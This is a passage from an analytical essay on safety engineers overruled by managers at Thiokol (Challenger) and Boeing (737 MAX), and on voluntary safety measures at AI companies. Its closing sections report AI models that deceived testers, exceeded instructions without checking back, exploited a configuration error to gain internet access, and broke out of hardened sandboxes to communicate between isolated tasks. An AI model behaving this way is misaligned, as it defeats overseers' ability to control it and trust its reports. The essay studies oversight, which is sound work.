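4. NASA challenged the recommendation. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by it, though he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy argued that the data didn't show what Thiokol claimed.
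5. At about 10:30 p.m., Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and Thiokol's people talked among themselves for half an hour. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing, with a sketch and with photographs of the soot from January 1985, until they saw that nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. He, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, settled the matter without polling the engineers.
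6. At about 11 p.m., Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody spoke. McDonald, who was with the NASA managers in Florida, went on objecting after the call, and they told him that it wasn't his concern.
7. Before midnight, Mulloy and Reinartz spoke to Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea. They didn't mention the seals. Challenger launched at 11:38 the next morning.

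Thiokol could in practice veto the launch, because Hardy had said he wouldn't go ahead without the company's approval. Hardly anyone could ask for a better position than the engineers had at 9:30 that evening, with their vice president presenting their case and the company's official recommendation on their side. They prevailed for perhaps an hour. But they could only advise, while the veto belonged to Kilminster and the managers around him, and the engineers lost when those managers were no longer willing to use it against their largest customer.

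Boisjoly said that no engineer in the room spoke in favor of launching, before or after the break. About ten engineers took part in the discussion, but four managers made the decision.

Managers at Thiokol and Marshall overruled the engineers' warning, and it never reached Aldrich or Moore. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the launch would have gone ahead if the top officials had known everything, and the launch director testified that he would have waited until the temperature reached 53°F. OpenAI's executives, by contrast, had heard the warnings about model tests that they set aside in 2026.

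That testimony came after seven deaths, and Rockwell's experience on launch morning makes it harder to accept. Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself, told Aldrich directly that it couldn't assure him the launch was safe, because nobody knew where the ice on the launch pad would fly at ignition. Aldrich consulted NASA's own engineers, who expected no serious damage, and went ahead. Rockwell had worded its objection vaguely, and ice did not cause the accident, but taking the objection to a more senior official did not delay the launch.

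### Who had to prove what

Before a normal launch, the contractor had to show that its hardware was ready. Lund testified that on January 27 the roles switched, and Thiokol was trying to prove that the motor would fail but couldn't. Boisjoly described the same reversal, and said that when NASA people asked him to quantify his concern, he could not.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose a seal has a one-in-eight chance of failing. If engineers must show that it is safe, they can't, and the launch waits. If they must show that it will fail, they can't do that either, because it will probably work, and the launch goes ahead on the same evidence.

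NASA's managers didn't accept that they had reversed the burden of proof. Mulloy said Thiokol had asked for the private discussion, and Hardy said the questioning was no harsher than on many earlier flights. Hardy also said that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. But he and Mulloy had challenged a recommendation *not* to launch as if it needed the strong evidence normally required of a recommendation to launch, and Lund understood them to be requiring that evidence, whatever they intended.

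NASA's own launch rules set the minimum here, rather than an outside regulator. In the Boeing 737 MAX case, by contrast, engineers checked their employer's work on behalf of a government agency. NASA's rules had no temperature limit for the joints. McDonald believed that the motor was qualified only down to 40°F, but Mulloy replied that this figure meant the average temperature of the fuel, which was still about 55°F. McDonald called that interpretation asinine, since a huge mass of fuel would stay warm for hours in any weather.

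Mulloy also complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might not be able to fly until April under it. He had a point about the delays, because if 53°F was the right limit for Challenger, it was probably right for every winter launch. The engineers were in effect asking NASA to postpone any launch in colder weather.

On the morning of the launch, an inspection team using an infrared thermometer measured about 25°F on the left booster and 8°F near the bottom of the right one, close to the joint that failed. The team didn't report the readings because no launch rule covered surface temperature.

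### The numbers that nobody put together

The evidence against launching was stronger than anyone on the call realized. Simonoff (1999) lists the joint temperature and how many of the six rings were damaged for 23 of the 24 earlier flights. The boosters from the other flight sank and couldn't be inspected. Seven of the 23 flights had damage in the joints between segments, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The managers looked only at flights with damage, and those seven temperatures show no obvious pattern on their own.

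Including the 16 undamaged flights shows a relationship between temperature and damage, because all of them flew at 66°F or warmer. All four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250.

Cold flights had damage more often even among the 15 flights after NASA raised the leak-check pressure in these joints. Six of the 15 had damage, including all four cold ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four would be among the six is about 1 in 90. This comparison excludes earlier flights because none of them were cold, so including them could confuse the effect of temperature with that of the higher pressure.

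Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley went further in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), a paper whose introduction the University of Waterloo reprints as a lesson in judging a trend from only part of the data. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an event changes with some other quantity. Fitted to Simonoff's table, the equation is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × T

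Here *p* is the probability that any one ring suffers damage, *T* is the temperature in Fahrenheit, and the logarithm is natural. At 31°F, the Commission's figure for the joints at launch, the right-hand side is about 1.50, so *p* is about 82%. At 60°F it is about −1.85, so *p* is about 14%. The expected number of damaged rings, out of six, is about five at 31°F and less than one at 60°F.

A shuttle may survive a damaged ring if the backup holds. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated the probability of a catastrophic failure in these joints as at least 13% at 31°F and at least 2% at 60°F, so waiting for a 60°F day would have greatly reduced the risk. Neither figure is precise, and the 31°F estimate required extrapolating 22 degrees below the coldest flight in the data. Even so, a 2% risk would be alarming for any passenger vehicle, which supports the engineers' private view that the shuttle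 shouldn't have been flying at all until someone fixed the joint.

Counting erosion by joint made the problem look small. A NASA exhibit from the hearings showed erosion in 6 of 171 joints between segments, or 3.5%. But a shuttle had six of these joints, so a 3.5% chance at each means about a 19% chance of erosion in at least one per launch, before allowing for cold.

### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

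In *Visual and Statistical Thinking*, Edward Tufte, an expert on the visual display of data, put much of the blame on the engineers, arguing that they had the right theory but displayed it terribly. Their 13 charts gave temperatures for only two of the 24 flights and left out flights without damage. One of the two was the cold flight of January 1985, but the other flew in October 1985 at 75°F and also had blow-by, so it looked like a counterexample to their theory. Tufte drew the chart he thought they needed, a scatterplot of damage against temperature for every flight, with the temperature forecast for Challenger's launch far to the left. He wrote that nobody would have dared to launch if the engineers had shown it.

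Robison and colleagues, including Boisjoly, replied that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's chart. They had calculated ring temperatures for only two flights, one warm and one cold. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures and other data in September 1985 but received nothing. Air temperatures would not have been enough anyway, because the rings took time to warm up. In January 1985 they were at 53°F when the air was at 64°F. Robison and colleagues also accused Tufte of mixing air and ring temperatures, and of scoring general damage when the engineers were worried about blow-by. The blow-by on the two flights was quite different. The warm flight left light gray soot along 30 to 40 degrees of the joint, while the cold one left jet-black soot along 80 degrees of one joint and 110 degrees of another.

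The reply is convincing about what the engineers could have done that night. Tufte is right that the undamaged flights were the key evidence, and the Commission made a similar point when it faulted both NASA and Thiokol for never analyzing the full history. But that failure happened months earlier, when someone with access to the records could have given them to the engineers. In-house experts depend on their employer for the data they need to challenge its decisions.

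A better chart also probably wouldn't have settled the matter. The engineers had already persuaded their own managers with the charts they had, but the managers changed their minds once the engineers were expected to prove that the seals would fail. A scatterplot would have made the danger much harder to dismiss, but it wouldn't have provided that proof.

### Pressure or drift?

One reading is that managers knowingly traded safety for schedule. The Commission came close to this view when it concluded that Thiokol reversed itself at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that Thiokol might lose the motor contract to a competitor if it didn't fix the seals, so its managers had reason to keep NASA happy. He thought the managers were under a lot of pressure that night, but Mason denied that NASA's remarks had much effect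 on him.

Vaughan rejected that reading in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the managers mostly followed NASA's procedures rather than weighing the danger against the schedule. Years of small decisions, each reasonable given the one before, had changed what risk they considered acceptable. Thiokol's case on January 27 was also weak by NASA's usual standards, with thin data and a temperature limit the company had never proposed before.

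The engineers' own conduct supports her. Boisjoly told the Commission that one of his charts that night gave the rationale for continuing to fly, and that he had been comfortable with flights in normal conditions. Russell, who worked on the seal task force, drafted the request to close the problem. So the people most worried about the seals had, like everyone else, come to accept some of the damage. But managers did not follow all the rules. NASA required Marshall to tell the program's senior managers about launch constraints, but Aldrich and Moore didn't know about this one or about the six consecutive waivers.

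Drift probably explains what happened from 1981 to mid-1985 better than pressure does, because few people at Thiokol then thought they were accepting a serious danger. It explains the night before the launch less well, because by then the engineers had noticed the danger and said so. Their managers still had to decide whether to stand by an unwelcome recommendation.

On either reading, a shortage of worried engineers was not the main problem, but the two readings differ on what adding safety staff would do. If managers trade safety for schedule, more staff will mostly produce more objections for them to override, unless some of the staff have a veto or can go to someone outside. If the whole group drifts, new staff who learn what is normal from their colleagues will drift too. In that case, it would help more to write down firm limits before the first anomaly and to bring in people who haven't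 spent years getting used to the damage.

### What happened afterwards

McDonald and Boisjoly told the Commission what had happened, and people both praised and condemned them for it, according to GlobalSpec. Thiokol demoted McDonald, then reversed the decision after members of Congress protested, and he went on to lead the redesign of the joints. Boisjoly left the company and spent much of his later life lecturing on engineering ethics. Ebeling said on television ten years later that he should have done more. McDonald kept his career partly because of the attention from Congress, and an engineer who objects to a launch that goes well can't count on that.

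NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years. It added a third O-ring and heaters to each joint, and set up a safety office at headquarters whose head reported directly to NASA's administrator. It also drew up a new method for ranking the parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle. The National Research Council's review of these efforts, *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), called the ranking method a significant step forward but expressed concerns about it, and used the O-rings to show how NASA could have analyzed trends and estimated risks.

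On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. NASA's original requirements did not allow foam to come loose and hit the shuttle, but this had happened on many flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was still in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, and managers refused.

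The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in August 2003 that NASA had not fixed the organizational failings behind Challenger. The agency still had safety staff and a safety office at headquarters, but the office had little direct authority over the shuttle program, which paid for much of the safety work meant to check it. The Board also found that Columbia's engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

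## Boeing 737 MAX: engineers who checked their own employer for the regulator

The Boeing 737 MAX is the newest version of a passenger jet designed in the 1960s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the United States, certified the MAX as safe in March 2017. On October 29, 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on March 10, 2019, killing all 157 aboard. In both accidents, a faulty sensor triggered software that kept pushing the plane's nose down.

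On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers could only advise their managers. Some of Boeing's engineers were in a stronger position because they approved parts of the MAX on the FAA's behalf. If formal authority is what insiders usually lack, these engineers should have fared better.

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on an 18-month investigation and an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Much of the evidence is Boeing's own emails and meeting notes, which don't depend on the staff's politics, although the staff chose what to quote.

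The MAX is also a nearly pure case of minimum compliance. After the crashes, Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the regulations. FAA staff who reviewed the software after the Lion Air crash found gaps in what Boeing had told them, but no "noncompliances". The House committee took this as proof that the rules were inadequate, since an aircraft that met them had crashed twice in five months.

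### How Boeing's employees came to act for the FAA

Under delegated oversight, a company's own employees carry out checks on behalf of the regulator. The FAA has relied on this for more than 50 years because its staff is limited and the manufacturer's engineers know their aircraft best. Aviation regulators in other countries do the same.

In 2005, the FAA set up a program that authorizes companies to run units of employees who act for the agency. Boeing has had this authorization since 2009. During the MAX program, the members of its unit were called authorized representatives. Boeing chose and paid them, and the unit's lead administrator was a Boeing vice president. The representatives used tests and inspections to check that systems met the FAA's requirements. The FAA was supposed to keep the riskiest work for itself and review the rest before it issued a certificate.

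In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91, or nearly nine-tenths.

The FAA already knew that these employees had divided loyalties. Its investigators had found some of them representing Boeing's interests instead of the agency's, and in a 2015 settlement it required that the unit's top two officials "will not advocate" for the company. In apparent conflict with that settlement, the unit's deputy lead administrator wrote to the FAA in January 2019, three months after the Lion Air crash, proposing that pilots receive only the lowest level of training on the software involved.

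Representatives also had a narrower duty than their title suggests. The House committee documented four instances in which representatives knew something important about the MAX and apparently didn't tell the FAA. Not all of these omissions broke a rule. Representatives had to judge whether the design met the requirements, and in several cases no rule obliged them to report a danger the requirements didn't cover.

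### What the software did

The MAX had larger engines than the previous generation, the 737 NG, mounted in a different position. This made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, known as the angle of attack, became too high.

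The MAX had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time, changing sides with each flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down, and would do so again after the pilots corrected it, unless they knew how to cut its power. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful late in the program. The original version worked only at higher speeds and could turn the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing didn't repeat its analysis of what would happen if something failed.

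Boeing knew how to build a safer version of MCAS because it had already put one on a tanker for the U.S. Air Force. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the control stick.

### The question about a single sensor

On December 17, 2015, a Boeing engineer who was also an authorized representative emailed colleagues to ask whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS, or whether the software did some checking. Boeing later delivered the aircraft with MCAS dependent on one sensor.

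The issue came up again on June 13, 2016, when MCAS counteracted a test pilot's attempts to adjust the aircraft's trim. The same engineer recommended examining the behavior through Boeing's formal process for tracking problems. Two days later, someone asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it didn't on either of the flights that crashed.

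Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. The answer was no, except that a pilot countering MCAS could over time end up with the aircraft badly out of trim, which is roughly what happened to the crews in both crashes.

Participants in a review meeting on June 22 settled the matter by agreeing to a small change in when MCAS would activate, described in the minutes as an "easy fix". They noted "no real requirement violation". They saw no need to redesign MCAS to guard against a false sensor reading, because other systems, such as the device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall, would also react. They planned no further flight tests.

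So the concern was resolved on paper, and the engineer didn't take it to the FAA. It apparently didn't reach the program's leaders either. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the House committee that when he approved the more powerful MCAS in March 2016, he didn't know that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on the program's engineers.

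Boeing told the committee that a group of technical experts and pilots had considered a faulty sensor and concluded, from their collective expertise, that a crew could manage it with well-understood techniques. This may be an honest account of what they thought. The engineer's question also looks more exceptional in hindsight than it was, because engineers must ask thousands of such questions about any new airliner, and most of the reassuring answers they get are probably right.

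But the reasoning was poor even without hindsight. Those at the meeting treated the other alarms as a reason not to worry about MCAS, without testing how pilots would cope with all of them together. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, later found that several alarms at once can increase a crew's workload, and that the crews had not reacted as Boeing assumed. The official Lion Air accident report also identified the design's reliance on one sensor as a weakness.

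Managers had overruled Thiokol's engineers, but the doubts at Boeing met resistance mainly from other engineers and test pilots. This is a problem for premise 2, that insiders know the risks and want more than the law requires. Some at Boeing did, but others with similar expertise thought that meeting the requirements was enough.

### Ten seconds in a simulator

In 2012, almost four years before that meeting, Boeing tested an unwanted MCAS activation in a flight simulator. One pilot, with help from a crewmate, dealt with it in about four seconds, the time FAA guidance allows for a similar failure. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", which in aviation means a failure expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft.

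The engineer who reported the results asked two test pilots how Boeing should classify the failure. "Hazardous" might be enough if pilots who were trained in MCAS or knew about it could be expected to react quickly. If some would be too slow, the rating should be "catastrophic". Under FAA guidance, no single failed part should be able to cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would have made it very hard to justify relying on one sensor.

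Boeing chose a rating too low to require a second sensor. It then made sure most pilots wouldn't know about MCAS. On March 30, 2016, hours after senior managers approved the more powerful version, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

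Between 2015 and 2018, Boeing recorded the ten-second response in at least six internal documents. At least four authorized representatives knew of it, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing said it had no obligation to share the documents. Teal, the program's chief engineer, said he hadn't known about the result when he approved the redesign.

One slow response is weak evidence, but it was a good reason to repeat the test with more pilots, including some who didn't know what was coming.

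### How the training goal shaped the answers

Boeing had promised airlines that pilots who flew the 737 NG could switch to the MAX without simulator training. Such training is expensive, and some airlines had few simulators or none. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would have to cut the price of every MAX it delivered to the airline by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and an option on 191 more, so the total could have been close to $400 million.

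Teal called the lower level of training a "design objective". This objective gave Boeing a reason to present MCAS as unimportant. At a meeting in June 2013, employees agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring a "greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative approved of the plan. Boeing announced in 2014 that pilots wouldn't need a simulator course, two years before the FAA decided.

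The FAA provisionally accepted computer-based training in August 2016 and estimated that it would take about two hours. A month later, Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for their work on it. Forkner wrote in 2017 that Boeing would go "face to face" with any regulator who tried to require a simulator, and he talked at least one airline out of using one.

This goal could affect safety without anyone telling an engineer to hide a danger, because the reassuring answer to each technical question also protected the sales promise. Adding a second sensor might have raised awkward questions about how serious MCAS was, and telling pilots about MCAS might have led the FAA to demand more training.

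The clearest example is synthetic airspeed, a system that estimates an aircraft's speed from other data, such as GPS and the angle of attack. It gives pilots a backup when the normal speed sensors fail and can help reveal a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing's 787 already had it. Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, said he had pressed for it on the 737 and that senior managers refused because of cost and training. According to an internal complaint reported in the press, engineers raised it with managers three times, and Teal made the final decision.

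Ewbank gave his account after the crashes, when he had reason to judge the decision harshly, but earlier records support much of it. In February 2013 a technical pilot warned that making the system standard would probably jeopardize the training goal. A Boeing document from March 2014 recommended the system for both the 737 NG and the MAX, as one of eight changes to reduce accidents in which pilots lose control. The House committee thought the system might have given the Lion Air crew another clue that a sensor had failed, though the Ethiopian crew crashed even after diagnosing the problem correctly.

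Ewbank was overruled, and he couldn't appeal to the law because it didn't require the system. He wrote that in 2015 his manager had argued against it by saying, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, said that he hadn't heard of the proposal until the press reported it, and that Boeing sometimes turned down changes because of schedule, cost or "functionality that wasn't required".

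### Ed Pierson's request to stop the production line

Ed Pierson was a senior manager, not an authorized representative, at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX. He had served 30 years in the U.S. Navy and its reserves. On June 9, 2018, he emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 program, to say that workers were exhausted and that schedule pressure was leading them to bypass established processes. He asked Campbell to pause the line so that staff could safely finish the 38 incomplete aircraft standing outside the factory.

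Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule, but it took Pierson more than five weeks to get a meeting. Pierson later testified that he told Campbell the military would stop in such circumstances, and that Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing went ahead with plans to increase production from 47 to 52 aircraft a month. Pierson retired early that August.

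Boeing made an estimated $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, or roughly $620 million to $780 million a month at peak production. Pierson was asking the company to delay a large part of that money, a direct test of premise 4, that insiders keep their power when using it is expensive. Campbell heard the request but, in practice, overruled Pierson too.

After the Lion Air crash, Pierson wrote to Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and spoke to one of its lawyers. In February 2019 he wrote to every member of the board and received no answer. The second crash came less than three weeks later. He then wrote to the FAA, which interviewed him only after members of Congress pressed it to.

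Muilenburg testified that Boeing had added quality checks and addressed some of Pierson's concerns, but confirmed that it hadn't changed the production rate. The House committee found no evidence that the problems Pierson described contributed to either crash. His case is still relevant because he couldn't get the production line stopped, even though he had seniority, a specific complaint and access to the person in charge.

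### Pressure on the representatives

Boeing surveyed its unit about this kind of pressure in November 2016, during the MAX's certification. More than 520 members took part, and a whistleblower later gave the survey to the House committee.

| Question | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Had experienced what they saw as undue pressure | 39% |
| Worried about consequences if they reported such pressure | 29% |

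If the first share applied to everyone who took part, about 200 people had felt undue pressure. Of those who had, 80% had felt it more than once. In their comments, they mentioned heavy workloads, the schedule and the confusion of being both Boeing's expert and the FAA's representative.

The survey measured what people perceived, so it can't show how often pressure changed a decision. It does show that Boeing knew of the problem before the MAX carried any passengers. Muilenburg responded that 97% of employees in the survey understood how to report undue pressure. But knowing how to report pressure is of limited use to someone who fears the consequences. John Hamilton, Boeing's chief engineer at the time of the hearings, said that the company trained managers in how to treat representatives, and that the FAA had audited its practices and agreed with them.

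Going to the FAA might not have been enough either. In the agency's February 2020 draft survey of its safety staff, 49% of respondents thought safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason employees didn't report them. FAA managers had also overruled the agency's experts in Boeing's favor, including over lightning protection on the 787 and the rudder cables on the MAX.

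### What Boeing and the FAA said about the certification

Boeing said it had told the FAA "on numerous occasions" that MCAS had changed, and that FAA staff had watched the new version during test flights. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had originally presented MCAS as a rarely activated modification of an existing system, so the FAA's engineers didn't examine it closely. An international team of regulators found that Boeing hadn't updated some of the certification documents after the redesign. These accounts are compatible, since some FAA staff probably saw the new version during test flights while colleagues judged its safety from documents that described the old one.

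In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and said it didn't have the data to justify a grounding. In May 2019 its acting head, Dan Elwell, told Congress that MCAS seemed to him a safety-critical system, a label that would have brought much closer scrutiny.

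Boeing's claim of compliance had one clear exception. The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software error disabled the alert on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing noticed the error in August 2017, and an authorized representative agreed to delay the repair until 2020. The company didn't tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash. Elwell said that safety regulations didn't require the alert, but that Boeing had to provide it once it was part of the approved design. The FAA had taken no action against Boeing over the faulty alert by the time the House committee reported.

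Boeing had added the alert voluntarily, and certification then made it compulsory, much as SB 53 can turn an AI company's published promise into a legal duty. Boeing's duty had little effect because the people responsible for checking compliance worked for Boeing.

### The 2020 reform and what came after

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires the FAA to approve new members of a company's unit, bars supervisors from interfering with their work, and requires manufacturers to tell the agency about safety-critical systems. Congress also ordered outside experts to examine whether companies like Boeing had a culture in which the arrangement could work.

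The experts reported in February 2024, after holding more than 250 interviews and reviewing seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. They found that Boeing's reorganization of the unit had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate against members through salaries and furlough rankings, and the experts thought this affected how well members could do their delegated work.

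Members of the unit were among the employees who doubted that they could report problems openly and without retaliation. Koenig (2024) reported that the experts also saw a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers over safety. Employees had these doubts five years after the second crash, at a company that Congress, prosecutors and the press had been watching closely, so a lack of outside attention can't explain them.

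In its September 2024 *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*, the FAA accepted all 53 of the experts' recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone. The agency said it was tracking the completion of each one.

A year later, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It said that an employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had judged noncompliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The FAA did learn of the pressure this time, which is an improvement on 2016, but the pressure was much the same even though the law now forbade it.

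### A regulator and a science that AI companies don't have

Boeing couldn't deliver a MAX until the FAA had certified it. An AI company in the United States needs no such approval, so a safety researcher who thinks a model is dangerous can't warn an agency that is about to decide whether to allow it. Boeing's representatives could warn the FAA before it decided, and the House committee thought the FAA would probably have examined MCAS far more closely if it had understood the system. But the information didn't get from Boeing's employees to the FAA. A licensing regime for AI that relied on company staff, or on outside evaluators embedded in the companies, would have to solve the same problem.

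The science of failure is also much more settled in aviation than in AI. Aviation engineers have long agreed on what counts as a catastrophe and on why a single broken part shouldn't cause one. They knew that angle-of-attack sensors fail, because birds and ground equipment had been damaging them for decades. AI safety researchers have no comparable agreement on which test result makes a model too dangerous to release.

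Even at Boeing, though, the decisive assumption was that pilots would react to a failure in time, and it was much less settled. The international team of regulators could find no studies to support the FAA's guidance on how quickly pilots recognize and respond to a failure. Boeing's engineers had a firm rule against relying on a single part, but it applied only to failures rated catastrophic, and Boeing had used its assumption about pilots to avoid that rating.

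## Where AI companies do more than the law requires, and who brought it about

Boeing treated detailed aviation rules as its target. AI companies face much looser rules, and yet they have taken several precautions that no law required. Some of these may be the work of safety staff acting as a counterweight. A precaution counts as good evidence of that if it passes three tests:

- Law: it went beyond what the law required at the time.
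- Cost: the company gave up something that mattered, such as sales, time or secrecy.
- Cause: there is evidence that safety staff brought it about, rather than customers, fear of lawsuits, bad publicity or the prospect of regulation.

Suppose a bank won't buy a chatbot until the developer adds a fraud filter, and the developer's safety team builds one. No law required the filter, but it made the developer money, and the developer added it because the bank insisted. If the safety team had instead persuaded the developer to add the filter over the sales department's objections, and the developer had lost the bank's business as a result, the filter would have passed all three tests.

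The cause test is the hardest to apply, because companies rarely publish the arguments that lead to a decision. Crediting their safety staff in public also makes companies look principled, so they have a reason to do it.

### The first safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December and Google DeepMind's framework in May 2024. Each company promised to match any dangerous capability its tests found with a safeguard, or to hold the model back. Anthropic's policy clearly went beyond what the law required, because SB 53 did not take effect until more than two years later.

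Safety researchers did much to bring about the frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, promoted the idea in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. But governments were also pushing for them. Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write frameworks. By late 2025, 12 had published one, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025).

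The promises were easy to make at first, because a company loses nothing by pledging to hold back a model that nobody can build yet. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. Most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Still, legislators later made frameworks compulsory, so the people who drafted a voluntary document in 2023 helped decide what every large developer must now publish. This is probably the most lasting thing safety staff have achieved, and they did it when the promises demanded little of their companies.

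### Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave access only to a limited group of organizations, under a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, that its framework had not required the restriction. SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework, so the restriction went beyond Anthropic's legal obligations, including those created by its own promises.

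Anthropic gave up sales, at least for a while, by limiting access to Mythos. It also drew a great deal of attention and got the model to some of the world's largest technology companies, so the net cost is hard to estimate. Its testers must have had a large part in the decision, since they measured what the model could do. But a major hack carried out with Mythos would have worried Anthropic's lawyers and executives too, and outsiders can't tell whether safety staff had to talk anyone out of a general release.

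OpenAI faced a similar choice that summer with GPT-6 Astra. It slowed the release because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached "critical", the highest risk level in its framework. OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity and described stronger protections against harmful use. In an earlier post, OpenAI had said it would limit access to the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities.

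The law required some of this delay, because by 2026 SB 53 obliged OpenAI to follow its own framework. But OpenAI was rewriting that framework in the same month that it first came close to the top threshold. The rewrite may have been sensible, since nobody in 2023 knew what a model near that threshold would look like, but it could also weaken OpenAI's promise just as it began to matter.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the training pause

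OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of safety staff's influence than either of these. The model was due in October, and OpenAI expected it to carry out more complex tasks with less human help. The company cancelled the release after researchers raised concerns in internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It would also go beyond its instructions without checking back, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

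Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most capable models. One of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

American law did not require OpenAI to cancel the planned launch or pause training, though Europe's duty to mitigate risk may partly explain the cancellation. Both decisions set OpenAI back, but when it cancelled the launch it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, which it had released less than four weeks earlier. The pause lasted only 11 days, and training resumed on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

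OpenAI also rebuilt its training environments to work offline and had its strongest models attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the attacking agents found ways to break out of hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that the company had meant to isolate.

It is much less clear that safety staff caused the two decisions, because OpenAI was under unusual pressure from outside:

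- It announced the pause only hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites, as Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported. Lawmakers were already pressing AI companies to slow down.
- Florida was trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau and colleagues.
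- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly agreed earlier that month that the industry should slow down. Releasing a model that his own researchers distrusted would have been embarrassing.
- GPT-6.1 Astra's faults also made it a worse product, because customers don't want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions.

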